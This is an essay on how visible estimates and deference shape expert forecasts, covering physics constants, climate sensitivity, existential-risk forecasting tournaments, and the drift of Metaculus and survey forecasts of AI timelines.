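The first four results are all within 5 km/s of each other and about 16 to 21 km/s too low. I calculate that if their errors had been independent and as large as the stated uncertainties, they would have agreed this closely only just over 1% of the time. Anderson made two of the measurements, so the four weren't fully independent. But the physicist Raymond Birge, who had recommended a value of 299,776 ± 4 km/s in 1942, later found that eight results, from six investigators using four methods, agreed about twice as well as they should have.

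Birge's explanation was that a precise experiment has many faults at first, which give results far from the accepted value. The investigator looks for the causes and corrects them until the result is close to the accepted value, and "then he stops!" Each correction may be justified, but the faults that push the result toward the accepted value are likely to survive.

The American physicist Samuel Barnett appears to have done this with another constant, the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its spin. In 1915, Einstein and de Haas expected a value of 1 and measured 1.02, but the correct value is about 2. As Jeng recounts in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Barnett had independently found values of 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas' result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. We therefore have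 his results from before and after he saw the other number, which is rare outside laboratory studies of advice.

Richard Feynman told a similar story about the charge of the electron, though the historical record doesn't support it very well. Robert Millikan's value was slightly too low because he had used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later physicists each got a slightly higher value than the last until they reached the right one, because they looked harder for mistakes when a result was far above Millikan's. If this had happened, it would be a clear example of predictable drift.

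SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists published values. In units of $10^{-19}$ coulombs, Millikan reported 1.592 in 1913 and again in 1917, and the modern value is 1.602. The next measurements on the list are 1.592 in 1928, 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931, the last slightly above the modern value. Later values move in both directions, and one from 1936 is only 1.585. The values therefore stayed near Millikan's and then jumped within about three years, as physicists began to rely on X-rays. The list includes only papers its compiler could obtain, so a slow rise among missing results is possible. But anyone who repeated Millikan's experiment with his figure for viscosity would have repeated his error even without copying his answer.

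The measured speed of light stayed at a wrong value for more than a decade and then jumped, so it didn't move gradually toward the right one either. A physicist in 1941 might have noticed that the results agreed too well, but could not have told from them whether the true value was higher or lower. These cases are evidence that visible numbers can make a group wrong and overconfident, but not of momentum.

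People who weren't trying to measure the speed of light helped correct its accepted value. During the Second World War, engineers who guided aircraft by radar found that their calculated distances were slightly off, and that assuming a higher speed of light removed most of the discrepancy. Aslakson, who used radar for surveying, changed the value only as a last resort, after checking his equipment and calculations for other errors. The Army Map Service had independently reached almost the same value.

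Physicists now sometimes prevent this problem by hiding the answer from themselves. William Fairbank's group thought they had found free quarks, with charges close to one third of the electron's. They then added a secret random number to their data and removed it only after finishing their calculations. The new charges were 0.19 and 0.25, which fit neither the quark model nor any other major theory. Blinding the data this way is similar to hiding the community prediction until a forecaster has answered.

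Results that agree too closely can still be right. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) describes 31 studies whose estimates of the distance to a nearby galaxy, the Large Magellanic Cloud, clustered suspiciously around a popular value, and suggests that peer pressure may have been the cause. The studies added less independent evidence than they seemed to, but a much more precise measurement in 2019 was within about 1% of the popular value.

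### A range that lasted for decades

Climate scientists have argued since the 1970s about *climate sensitivity*, the long-run warming expected if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. In 1979, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences led by Jule Charney estimated it at 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. By the usual account, Charney took one model that gave about 2 °C and another that gave about 4 °C, and allowed half a degree of error on either side. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, then kept the range for many years:

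| Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| IPCC, 1990 and 1995 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 °C | None |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | None |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 °C | 3 °C |

The original range lasted 28 years, returned in 2013, and stayed in use until 2021. In 1998, van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley called it an "anchoring device", in a somewhat different sense from the psychological one. They argued that a stable range gave scientists, modelers and policymakers something to agree on, and that scientists kept the numbers while changing how they interpreted them. They thought this imprecision helped make the concept durable. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, treats climate sensitivity as an especially stable *boundary object*, something that different groups can share while each uses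 it in its own way.

The meaning of the range has changed. Charney's panel described its 1.5 °C margin as a "probable error", which traditionally means a 50% chance that the truth is inside the range. Since 2001, the IPCC has called its ranges "likely", which means a chance of at least about two in three. If the uncertainty followed a bell curve, a range of 1.5–4.5 °C would imply a standard deviation of about 2.2 °C under Charney's definition and 1.6 °C under the IPCC's. So scientists may have become more confident even though the published numbers stayed the same.

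The rival explanation is that the range didn't change because the evidence stayed weak. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. Feedbacks such as extra water vapor and changes in clouds amplify this, and if $f$ is their combined strength, the total warming is roughly

$$\frac{1.2\ ^\circ\text{C}}{1-f}.$$

A value of 0.5 for $f$ gives 2.4 °C, 0.6 gives 3 °C, and 0.7 gives 4 °C. Small uncertainties about clouds therefore become large uncertainties about warming. Scientists could learn a lot about the climate and still not know enough about clouds to narrow the range. Successive generations of models continued to disagree about as much as before.

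The 2021 change fits this explanation fairly well. The newest models disagreed even more than the previous ones, but the IPCC relied less on them and combined separate evidence from physical processes, temperature records and ancient climates. Its new range corresponds to values of $f$ between 0.52 and 0.70, compared with 0.20 to 0.73 for the old range. The assessors were willing to abandon a familiar range once they had a strong enough case.

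But the IPCC might have lowered its upper limit for climate sensitivity sooner. In 2006, James Annan and Julia Hargreaves combined several lines of evidence and concluded that there was less than a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, yet the IPCC kept its upper limit for another fifteen years. Other scientists disputed whether those lines of evidence were independent, so the delay could have been due to either caution or attachment to the old number. I think the range lasted mainly because the evidence was weak, though its familiarity probably contributed.

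The 2021 range lies entirely inside the original one, and its best estimate is the same as Charney's. If there was herding, it kept the range too wide for a while but doesn't seem to have kept it around the wrong value, which is an important difference from the clustered measurements of the speed of light.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argue in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus anchors policymakers on expected outcomes and leads them to neglect more extreme possibilities.

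### Four months of argument

Experts can also exchange numbers and arguments for months and hardly converge at all. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, brought together 169 people. About half were *superforecasters*, who had a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. The tournament had four stages:

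1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams, sharing forecasts and arguments.
3. The organizers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Each team saw the work of another mixed team, and people made their final forecasts.

The XPT rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Because most questions about extinction won't resolve for decades, the organizers also rewarded people for correctly predicting what others would say.

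*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" during its forecasting tournament. At the end, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.1% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts.

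In the advice-taking experiments, people typically moved about a third of the way toward someone else's number. If the two groups had started at 0.38% and 3% and each had moved 30% of the way toward the other, they would have finished at about 1.2% and 2.2%. That would have closed more than half of the gap, but the groups did not converge nearly that much.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think people may have been looking for evidence that supported their existing views, which is easier when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. They also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, as we'd expect if they assumed that others think as they do.

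The participants had other reasons not to change their forecasts. Some experts had built careers on these risks, and a tournament that rewards persuasion may encourage people to act as advocates. Everyone had also committed to a number before seeing anyone else's, which tends to make people give other forecasts too little weight. But keeping a forecast can also be reasonable. A superforecaster who already knew that AI experts were worried learned little from seeing their median, and might think that people who worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its risks. An expert could think that a good record of forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

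Later events partly test which group should have moved. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that superforecasters underestimated it more. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Moving toward the experts would have improved the superforecasters' forecasts on such questions. This doesn't tell us much about extinction, since someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about how dangerous it will be.

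### An argument between people chosen to disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up project in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI: a "concerned" group of experts and a "skeptical" group made up mostly of superforecasters. They discussed why they disagreed and looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds.

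The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group accounted for nearly all the movement in percentage points, but percentage points are a poor measure of changes near zero. In log-odds, the concerned group moved about 5% of the way toward the skeptics and the skeptics about 3% of the way toward the concerned group, so the two groups were almost equally resistant to changing their forecasts.

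Persuasion may not explain even these small moves, because people chosen partly for their extreme first answers tend to give more moderate answers the next time.

The best question they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. Even this small expected narrowing is consistent with conservation of expected evidence. A coherent person can't expect her own forecast to move in a particular direction, but people who disagree can each expect the other's forecast to move. Suppose a concerned person at 20% thinks there is a 50% chance of some warning sign by 2030. She would go to 24% if it appeared and 16% if it didn't. A skeptic at 0.12% gives the sign only a 10% chance, and would go to 0.3% if it appeared and 0.1% if it didn't. Neither expects her own forecast to move on average. But if the true chance of the sign is 30%, their average later forecasts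 are 18.4% and 0.16%, so the gap shrinks by about 1.6 points.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong.

I think the tournament and the collaboration are good evidence that seeing opposing numbers and arguments doesn't automatically make people agree, but weaker evidence that forecasters resist a community prediction. These participants had thought about the subject and knew that the other number came from people they disagreed with, and the organizers had chosen the 22 for their disagreement. A casual forecaster who sees an anonymous median on an unfamiliar question has much less reason to defend her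 own view. People may also resist the other side while moving toward their own side, and the tournament's second stage gave them a chance to do this.

The institute now runs a panel that repeatedly surveys several hundred experts on AI and publishes the results. Members can look up earlier medians before they answer again, though it is unclear whether the questionnaire displays them. If many do look, small changes between surveys could mean that little news has arrived or that members are staying close to the last median. The institute could distinguish these explanations by showing the earlier results to a randomly chosen half of the panel and asking the other half not to look.

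## Whom people defer to on AI timelines and AI risk

Most people with a view on AI timelines (when AI will become capable enough to transform the world) have never joined an expert panel or entered a forecast on a platform. They read a few well-known people's numbers, talk to friends who have read the same ones, and tell others something like "median 2040". Nobody records what they thought before they saw those numbers, so it is hard to tell how many of their opinions were formed independently.

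### Eight opinions or one

*Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the concept to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factor in everyone else's. An independent impression can still include other people's arguments. If a friend explains why cheaper chips should bring advanced AI sooner, you can use that reasoning in your own estimate, but the fact that your friend believes the conclusion counts only toward your all-things-considered view.

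Suppose a newcomer's rough guess is 2070, and the eight people she asks all say 2040. If she gives the nine dates equal weight, she moves to about 2043. If each person's date has a typical error of 15 years and the errors are independent, the average of the eight has a typical error of about 5 years, so she has reason to feel fairly confident.

Now suppose that one of the eight did the research and the other seven took their date from that person. If she counts the source once, she moves only to 2055, and the 2040 estimate still has a typical error of 15 years. The seven told her what they believed, but they gave her only their all-things-considered views, so she couldn't tell that all eight dates came from one person.

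In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that this was happening on a large scale, and that everyone's knowledge of timelines came from perhaps ten people. He worried that people would become too confident, that the community would think it had largely settled the question, and that groups of friends would converge on similar dates for no good reason. He proposed that people say whom they were deferring to, and how.

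In a reply, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI was about to reach a certain threshold, saying they had heard it from smart people they trusted. He asked a couple of those people and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, so the agreement of a dozen people counted as roughly one opinion. Gaensbauer no longer remembered what the threshold was, but he said AI reached it about a year later.

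### A survey of whom people follow

Clarke also ran a survey in October 2022, described in *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023). It asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AI risk, whom they deferred to most, second most and third most. They could name themselves if they relied on their independent impression. The survey received 91 responses.

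Respondents most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Each of these two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. The next four were also well ahead of the rest: the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Weighting first choices more heavily than second and third choices changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

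Grouping people with related views makes the list look less varied. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's main report on timelines in one group because they rely on similar assumptions or arguments. He put Yudkowsky with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and left Kokotajlo on his own. This reduces the five leading people to three sources, and the group around Open Philanthropy is much larger than the other two. The totals count mentions, so a respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano added three to the same group. The grouping also reflects Clarke's judgment about whose arguments are similar, and he didn't measure how closely their forecast dates moved together.

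Metaculus ranked lower than Clarke expected, though he thought this was a good thing. The survey didn't ask for reasons. Asking people whom they defer to may make them think of individuals, or they may prefer to follow a forecaster whose arguments they can read rather than a median that comes without any. Some may also have thought that Metaculus users were following the same few people. Temporarily hiding the community prediction wouldn't do much to make these respondents more independent, since they mostly follow individuals.

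The survey has serious limits. Anyone could answer it, and it had no question about how much weight people gave each source. Respondents may also have disagreed about how much work it takes for a view to count as your own. One commenter suspected that people like to say they have their own view, and suggested that the results might only show whom people claim to defer to. But Clarke suspected that some of the less popular sources defer to the leading ones, so there may be more deference than the survey shows. The survey is decent evidence that a few sources had a lot of influence on this group, but it can't show whether anyone gave them too much weight or became less accurate as a result.

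### How one revision could move many dates

Cotra's 2020 report is an example of a shared source. It estimates how much computation training a transformative AI system would take, using *biological anchors* such as the computation a human brain performs or the computation involved in evolving one. It then forecasts when someone could afford that much. Cotra's median date was about 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

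People could depend on her report to different degrees. Some might adopt her date. Others might put their own numbers into her framework. In one of Clarke's sample statements, someone does this after thinking for half an hour and gets 2030. That date looks independent of hers, and it wouldn't change just because she changed one of her inputs, but it should change if she found a flaw in the framework. Others might never have read the report but trust a friend who had.

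Suppose 40% of a community give Cotra's date a weight of a half. Her ten-year revision then moves the community's average date by

$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 2 \text{ years}.$$

If everyone also gives a weight of 0.3 to the community's average date, the formula from Manski's reflection problem raises this to $2/(1-0.3)$, or about 2.9 years. Because people would hear about Cotra's revision at different times, the average would move gradually. Someone who read about the revision on the first day could predict the direction of that movement, even if Cotra's own change was a reasonable response to unforeseeable news.

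This route is possible, but there is no data showing that it happened. Anyone who shortened their timelines in 2022 had seen the same AI progress as Cotra, so they might have changed their minds without her. Clarke's survey came two months after Cotra's revision and didn't track how people's timelines changed. A good test would compare dated forecasts from before and after August 2022. If this route was important, people who said they deferred to Cotra should have shortened their timelines more than people who didn't, and mostly after she announced her change.

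### How much weight to give Yudkowsky

People can also defer to each other on how dangerous AI is. In 2022, Yudkowsky was publicly saying that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, was virtually certain to kill everyone. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk more than to anyone else smart who has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

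Garfinkel supported this with some of Yudkowsky's past predictions. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he apparently thought that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would need little computing power, improve itself and soon transform the economy. Recent progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had chosen unflattering examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better.

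Garfinkel's critics replied that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the clearest of these mistakes, that he had since disowned his writing from that period, and that the later predictions weren't clearly wrong. His age is a fair objection, but it doesn't address Garfinkel's complaint that Yudkowsky hadn't publicly taken the mistakes into account when forecasting AI.

One AI safety researcher made a more interesting objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought that readers should correct for this and then give the corrected view a lot of weight, because very few people had contributed as many important ideas. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% confident in the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%. If you cut his 90% in half and give the result 30% of the weight, you get

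$$0.3 \times 45\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 20.5\%.$$

This is about twice the 10% you would get by ignoring him, and the researcher argued that a factor of two rarely changes a decision about which AI safety work to fund. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, then preventing extinction from a pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it does so in half of cases. So people choosing between causes need to know roughly how large the risk is, not just that they should take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously.

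The first researcher also noted a problem with using track records to decide whom to trust. Some people publicly state their independent impressions, while others state their all-things-considered views, which take other people's opinions into account and are usually safer. If we compare the two directly, the people who defer will look better calibrated, and we may defer to people who are themselves deferring. Yudkowsky could therefore look somewhat more overconfident than he is if his public numbers leave out other people's opinions and his rivals' numbers include them.

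Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't done enough to defend his overall conclusion, but he still thought Yudkowsky's beliefs influenced people separately from his arguments. He cited the strong reaction to Yudkowsky's essay on "dying with dignity", which contained few substantial arguments. This is suggestive, but a vivid essay can upset people without changing their probabilities, and nobody measured their probabilities before and after the essay.

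### Did deference make timelines longer?

Kokotajlo has argued that deference made people's timelines too long. In an online exchange, another participant worried that people would start an information cascade by treating short timelines as the consensus without giving public evidence. Kokotajlo replied that cascades were one of the main reasons timelines were as long as they were. He had once asked readers of a post for both their "inside views" (another name for independent impressions) and their all-things-considered views. The timelines were notably shorter in their inside views.

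He called this weak evidence, which seems right. The poll was informal, and people who read and answer a post by someone known for short timelines may have unusually short timelines too. Such a group should move toward later dates when it takes other people's views into account. The poll suggests that deference lengthened these readers' stated timelines, but not that it made those timelines less accurate or that anyone was in a cascade in the economists' sense.

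Kokotajlo also thought that people who expected advanced AI within 15 years often kept quiet, partly because they considered their arguments dangerous to publish and partly because such views sounded crazy. If he was right, the public forecasts were a sample biased toward later dates, and even readers who weighed each one correctly would have expected advanced AI later than the full range of opinion implied.

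Both sides of the exchange could be partly right, because people see different numbers. Someone whose friends all say 2030 may move toward an earlier date than their own reasoning supports, and someone whose colleagues think the subject is science fiction may move toward a later one.

### When deferring makes sense

For an individual, deferring is often the right choice. Nobody has time to study every question that matters to them, and people who have spent years on AI forecasting have probably noticed things a newcomer would miss. Suppose an expert's date has a typical error of 10 years, yours has a typical error of 30, and the errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average gives your date only a tenth of the weight and has a typical error of about 9.5 years, so copying the expert would be almost as accurate.

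Copying an expert can be bad for the group. Suppose the expert's estimate is typically off by 10 years, and each of a hundred other people's estimates is typically off by 30. If those people make their own estimates and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by only 3 years. If they all copy the expert, it is typically off by 10. But errors about AI are unlikely to be independent, because people follow the same news and make similar assumptions. If each person's 30-year error includes a shared mistake that is typically 20 years, the average is typically off by about 20 years, and the group would do better to copy the expert. Thinking for yourself helps the group a lot only if you use evidence or methods that other people don't.

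It can also be hard to choose an expert. Emrik, a commenter on Clarke's proposal, noted that in a survey of philosophers, 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned toward theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. The specialists know more about the arguments, but people who already believe in God are probably more likely to specialize in the subject. People who already worry about AI risk could likewise be more likely to specialize in it.

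*why should i have opinions about ai timelines* (2026) describes a blogger's half-joking idea of rolling a die to choose a forecaster, then planning a career around that person's date. The forecasters all seemed smarter and better informed than the blogger, who saw no good way to choose between them. The post ultimately recommends "mindful" deference, which means learning the arguments well enough to understand why your chosen experts believe what they do.

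People who defer blindly can't update on their own. Someone who knows only that an expert says 2035 can't tell whether a new AI model should change that date, so they have to wait for the expert to revise it. If many people are waiting, their average forecast will lag behind the news by at least as long as the expert takes to respond.

### Reporting both numbers and naming sources

Some people try to avoid starting cascades by deferring less in public than they do in private. In a 2026 discussion, one commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The commenter explained in a footnote that they usually state probabilities somewhat closer to their own view than to their view after deferring to others, and that deferring would make their median somewhat later.

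This passes on more of the commenter's own evidence. But a listener can't work out either view from a number partway between the two. Without the footnote, a listener would probably think the commenter expected automation slightly sooner than they really did. Stating both numbers would avoid this.

A simpler option is to name the person you are deferring to. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), the researcher Tsvi writes that when people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave a technical explanation. He wishes he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting, and he knew some math. He also thinks the belief that human-level AI is less than ten years away is less of a consensus than it seems. If people said whose view they were repeating, critics could examine that person's argument and check whether that person really holds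 the view.

Wei Dai, another longtime writer on AI risk, objected that people planning careers in AI safety could have studied the big strategic questions themselves instead of deferring to Yudkowsky. Tsvi answered that he also wants people to defer less, but that they will always defer on some things and should limit the damage. Both are probably right, because saying "I got this from Yudkowsky" lets other people discount your opinion properly but doesn't help anyone notice if Yudkowsky is wrong.

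Naming sources seems clearly worthwhile, because it takes little effort and would have solved the problem of the newcomer who asked eight people. It works best if people name the original source and not just the friend who told them about it. But it could make famous forecasters even more visible and lead more people to anchor on them.

Reporting an independent impression as well is harder, because many people no longer know what they would have thought without hearing other people's dates. Emrik warns that when someone gives technical reasons for a timeline, listeners may think the reasons are persuading them when they are actually deferring to the speaker. An independent impression formed in ten minutes also isn't worth much, and listeners might give it too much weight. Independent impressions are therefore most useful from people who have done substantial work of their own.

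Nobody seems to have tested whether any of this improves people's estimates. Another commenter on Clarke's proposal suggested asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, asking again, and comparing their revised answers with a rule that multiplies the two people's odds. That rule is right only if the two people have separate evidence. If both got their number from the same report, the rule would count the report twice and treat a correct answer as a mistake. A better experiment would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants where the other person's number came from. If naming sources helps, people who learn that the number came from a report they have already read should change their estimates less than people who aren't told.

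## Have published AI forecasts drifted predictably?

If many people take their AI timelines from a few well-known forecasters, the published dates should move together, perhaps slowly enough that someone could predict the next move. The longest public record for checking this comes from two Metaculus questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.

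The easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass several tests, including one involving the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question asks about the "first general AI system". According to a post stored by Longterm Wiki, that system must pass a very hard Turing test, assemble a model Ferrari, and score highly on tests of academic knowledge and programming.

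### What the two medians did

No complete history of either question is available here in the form of daily values, but stored pages and forum discussions give the median at these times:

| When | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2022 fall | | About 2052 |
| May 2022 | | About 2035 |
| July 2022 | | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | | July 2043 |
| Mid-2024 | | Mid-2030 |
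| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The median date for general AI drifted later through 2021, moved about 17 years earlier in early 2022, and then moved seven years later between July and September. It then moved earlier again, reaching 2030 by mid-2024, and is now about two years later than that. The median for weakly general AI also reversed direction. It was October 18, 2025 when someone opened the prediction market shown in Mantic's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, but by February 2025 it had moved to October 2027.

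Some of these moves are probably noise. The general AI median moved seven months earlier between Longterm Wiki's copies of February 26 and March 15, 2026. Both copies show 650 comments, so the forecasters don't seem to have been discussing anything new. If Metaculus weights recent forecasts on date questions as it does on yes-or-no questions, the newest 57 of 1,800 forecasts carry half the total weight, and a few dozen people could have caused the whole change.

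While the median forecast was falling, a forum user fitted a straight line to it and found that it was moving 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. At that rate, the median would have reached the current date on October 9, 2025. Fitting only the forecasts from 2022 onward gave a rate of 16 years per year and a date of October 31, 2023. Both dates passed with the median still years in the future, so extending the trend would have predicted the later revisions poorly. Another user thought the chart showed one steep update in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat, noisy line, which is closer to what a crowd should produce when it responds to news quickly.

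### How far a median should move when nothing happens

The recent moves toward later dates could reflect time passing without the event, which pushes a median date back, rather than pessimism about AI progress.

In July 2025, the weakly general forecast had a quarter of its probability before December 28, 2025, half before May 2, 2027 and three quarters before May 9, 2030. Suppose December 28 arrives and nothing else has changed. Forecasters should discard the first quarter of the probability and find the middle of what remains. The new median is the date by which the original forecast gave a probability of

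$$25\% + \frac{75\%}{2} = 62.5\%.$$

The new median is halfway, in probability, between the old median and the old upper quartile, which puts it in the second half of 2028. By late July 2026, more of the original probability was on dates that had already passed, and the same calculation gives a median of roughly spring 2029.

The median in July 2026 was August 23, 2028. It had moved almost 16 months later in a year, but that was less than the July 2025 forecast implied. Forecasters may have responded to the year's news by expecting weakly general AI sooner than they had before. Or some may not have come back to remove the probability they had placed on dates that were now in the past. The median alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

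Passing time explains less of the drift in 2021. If forecasters gave general AI a 1% chance of arriving that year, its failure to arrive should have moved a median near 2050 only a few months later. A larger shift would need another cause. It would also be slightly odd, because 2021 brought a lot of evidence that larger AI models were more capable.

### Could anyone have foreseen the 2022 fall?

The dispute began while the median was falling. On April 18, 2022, after it had fallen by about five years, Yudkowsky complained about people updating in predictable directions and wondered what Metaculus forecasters would predict the site's own forecast to be three years later. On May 12, after the median had fallen by about another five years, he said he hadn't updated on the news himself. He later claimed the April remark as a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one".

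Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that these remarks weren't forecasts. The post compares them to those of a financial pundit who always says a recession may be coming and takes credit whenever the market falls. To earn credit, forecasters should state unambiguous predictions in advance, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Jotto999 praised Yudkowsky for making bets related to AI with the economist Bryan Caplan and with Paul Christiano, but Yudkowsky hadn't published a distribution that anyone could compare with the one on Metaculus.

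Another forecaster pointed out that it was easy to predict a five-year fall within three years. He gave an 80% chance that the median date for general AI would fall by at least five years in that time, and an 85% chance that it would rise by at least five. These figures imply at least a 65% chance of both, and both had happened by the time he commented again. He thought he deserved little credit, since he had predicted only that the median would be volatile, and he thought Yudkowsky deserved less.

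Yudkowsky's defenders had a better argument than the April remark. Several months earlier, before Metaculus moved from 2052 to 2035, he had written that his behavior suggested a median "well before 2050", which indicated that he expected an earlier date than the crowd did. They also said he was claiming only that Metaculus was wrong on one unusually hard question, which doesn't require him to be a better forecaster in general.

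Choosing the side toward which the crowd later moved deserves a little credit. Suppose you initially give a 10% chance that someone has real insight into AI timelines. If someone with insight has a 90% chance of choosing correctly and someone without it has a 50% chance, one correct choice should raise your 10% to about 17%. The choice also gives no evidence about how far or how soon the crowd should have moved, and "well before 2050" fits almost any later Metaculus median.

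Real news also arrived in the spring of 2022, including Google's language model PaLM, the image generator DALL-E 2, and Gato, a DeepMind system that performed hundreds of different tasks. Yudkowsky thought people could have reached shorter timelines without waiting for such results. He may be right, but to show this we would need to know what the evidence justified in 2021, and forecasters still disagree about what it justifies now. The order of events doesn't help much either, because one person who looked at the chart placed the turning point in December 2021, before these systems appeared, while others thought the data were too noisy to identify a month.

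The forecaster who rejected Yudkowsky's claim to credit agreed that Metaculus medians move in ways that good reasoners' forecasts wouldn't, but he blamed a lack of time. Only 601 people then had more than 1,000 points on the site, a total that someone could reach by forecasting on six questions, and they had thousands of questions to keep up to date. The general AI forecast even gave a 4% chance that AGI already existed. On this account, a few of the crowd's moves could be predictable without any copying, because someone who put more work into a neglected question could anticipate them.

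Yudkowsky's question about a forecast of a forecast suggests a proper test. People could bet on what a published median will be in a year, and researchers could compare those prices with the current median after allowing for the passage of time. A few such markets exist, including one copied by Mantic on what AI researchers will say about extinction in a later survey. Researchers would need more than one market to show that the median moves predictably, but a few hundred could be enough.

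### Researchers who answer alone

Nearly everyone who forecast on the weakly general question could have seen the community prediction first. The question opened on January 18, 2020, and its spot scoring time was two days later, so Metaculus probably hid the median only until then. The page also shows reasons that users suggested and voted on. In October 2025, "reliable >50-step agent chains" had one vote, and the possibility of an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna had 22.

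AI Impacts, a research group, provides a useful comparison because it surveys AI researchers individually. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence*, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the whole series, including a survey from December 2024 that came out only in September 2026:

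| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2060 as the forecast from the 2022 survey, so the forecast moved 12 or 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The researchers answered the 2023 survey in October, after what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months" that included the release of ChatGPT.

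A large group of people can therefore revise in the same direction without seeing a running median. The simplest explanation is that they saw the same AI progress. The timing also counts against the visible median being the main thing that slowed people's revisions. By the summer of 2022, the Metaculus median had moved well over a decade earlier, but the researchers' median was only two years earlier than in 2016. If hiding other people's answers made a group respond faster, the researchers should have moved first.

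But the two groups differ in many other ways. Metaculus users choose to work on questions about AGI, while only 10.3% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who rarely think about a subject can be slow to update even if they aren't anchoring on anything. The definitions also differ. And because there was no survey between 2016 and 2022, we don't know whether the researchers' median moved later and then came back.

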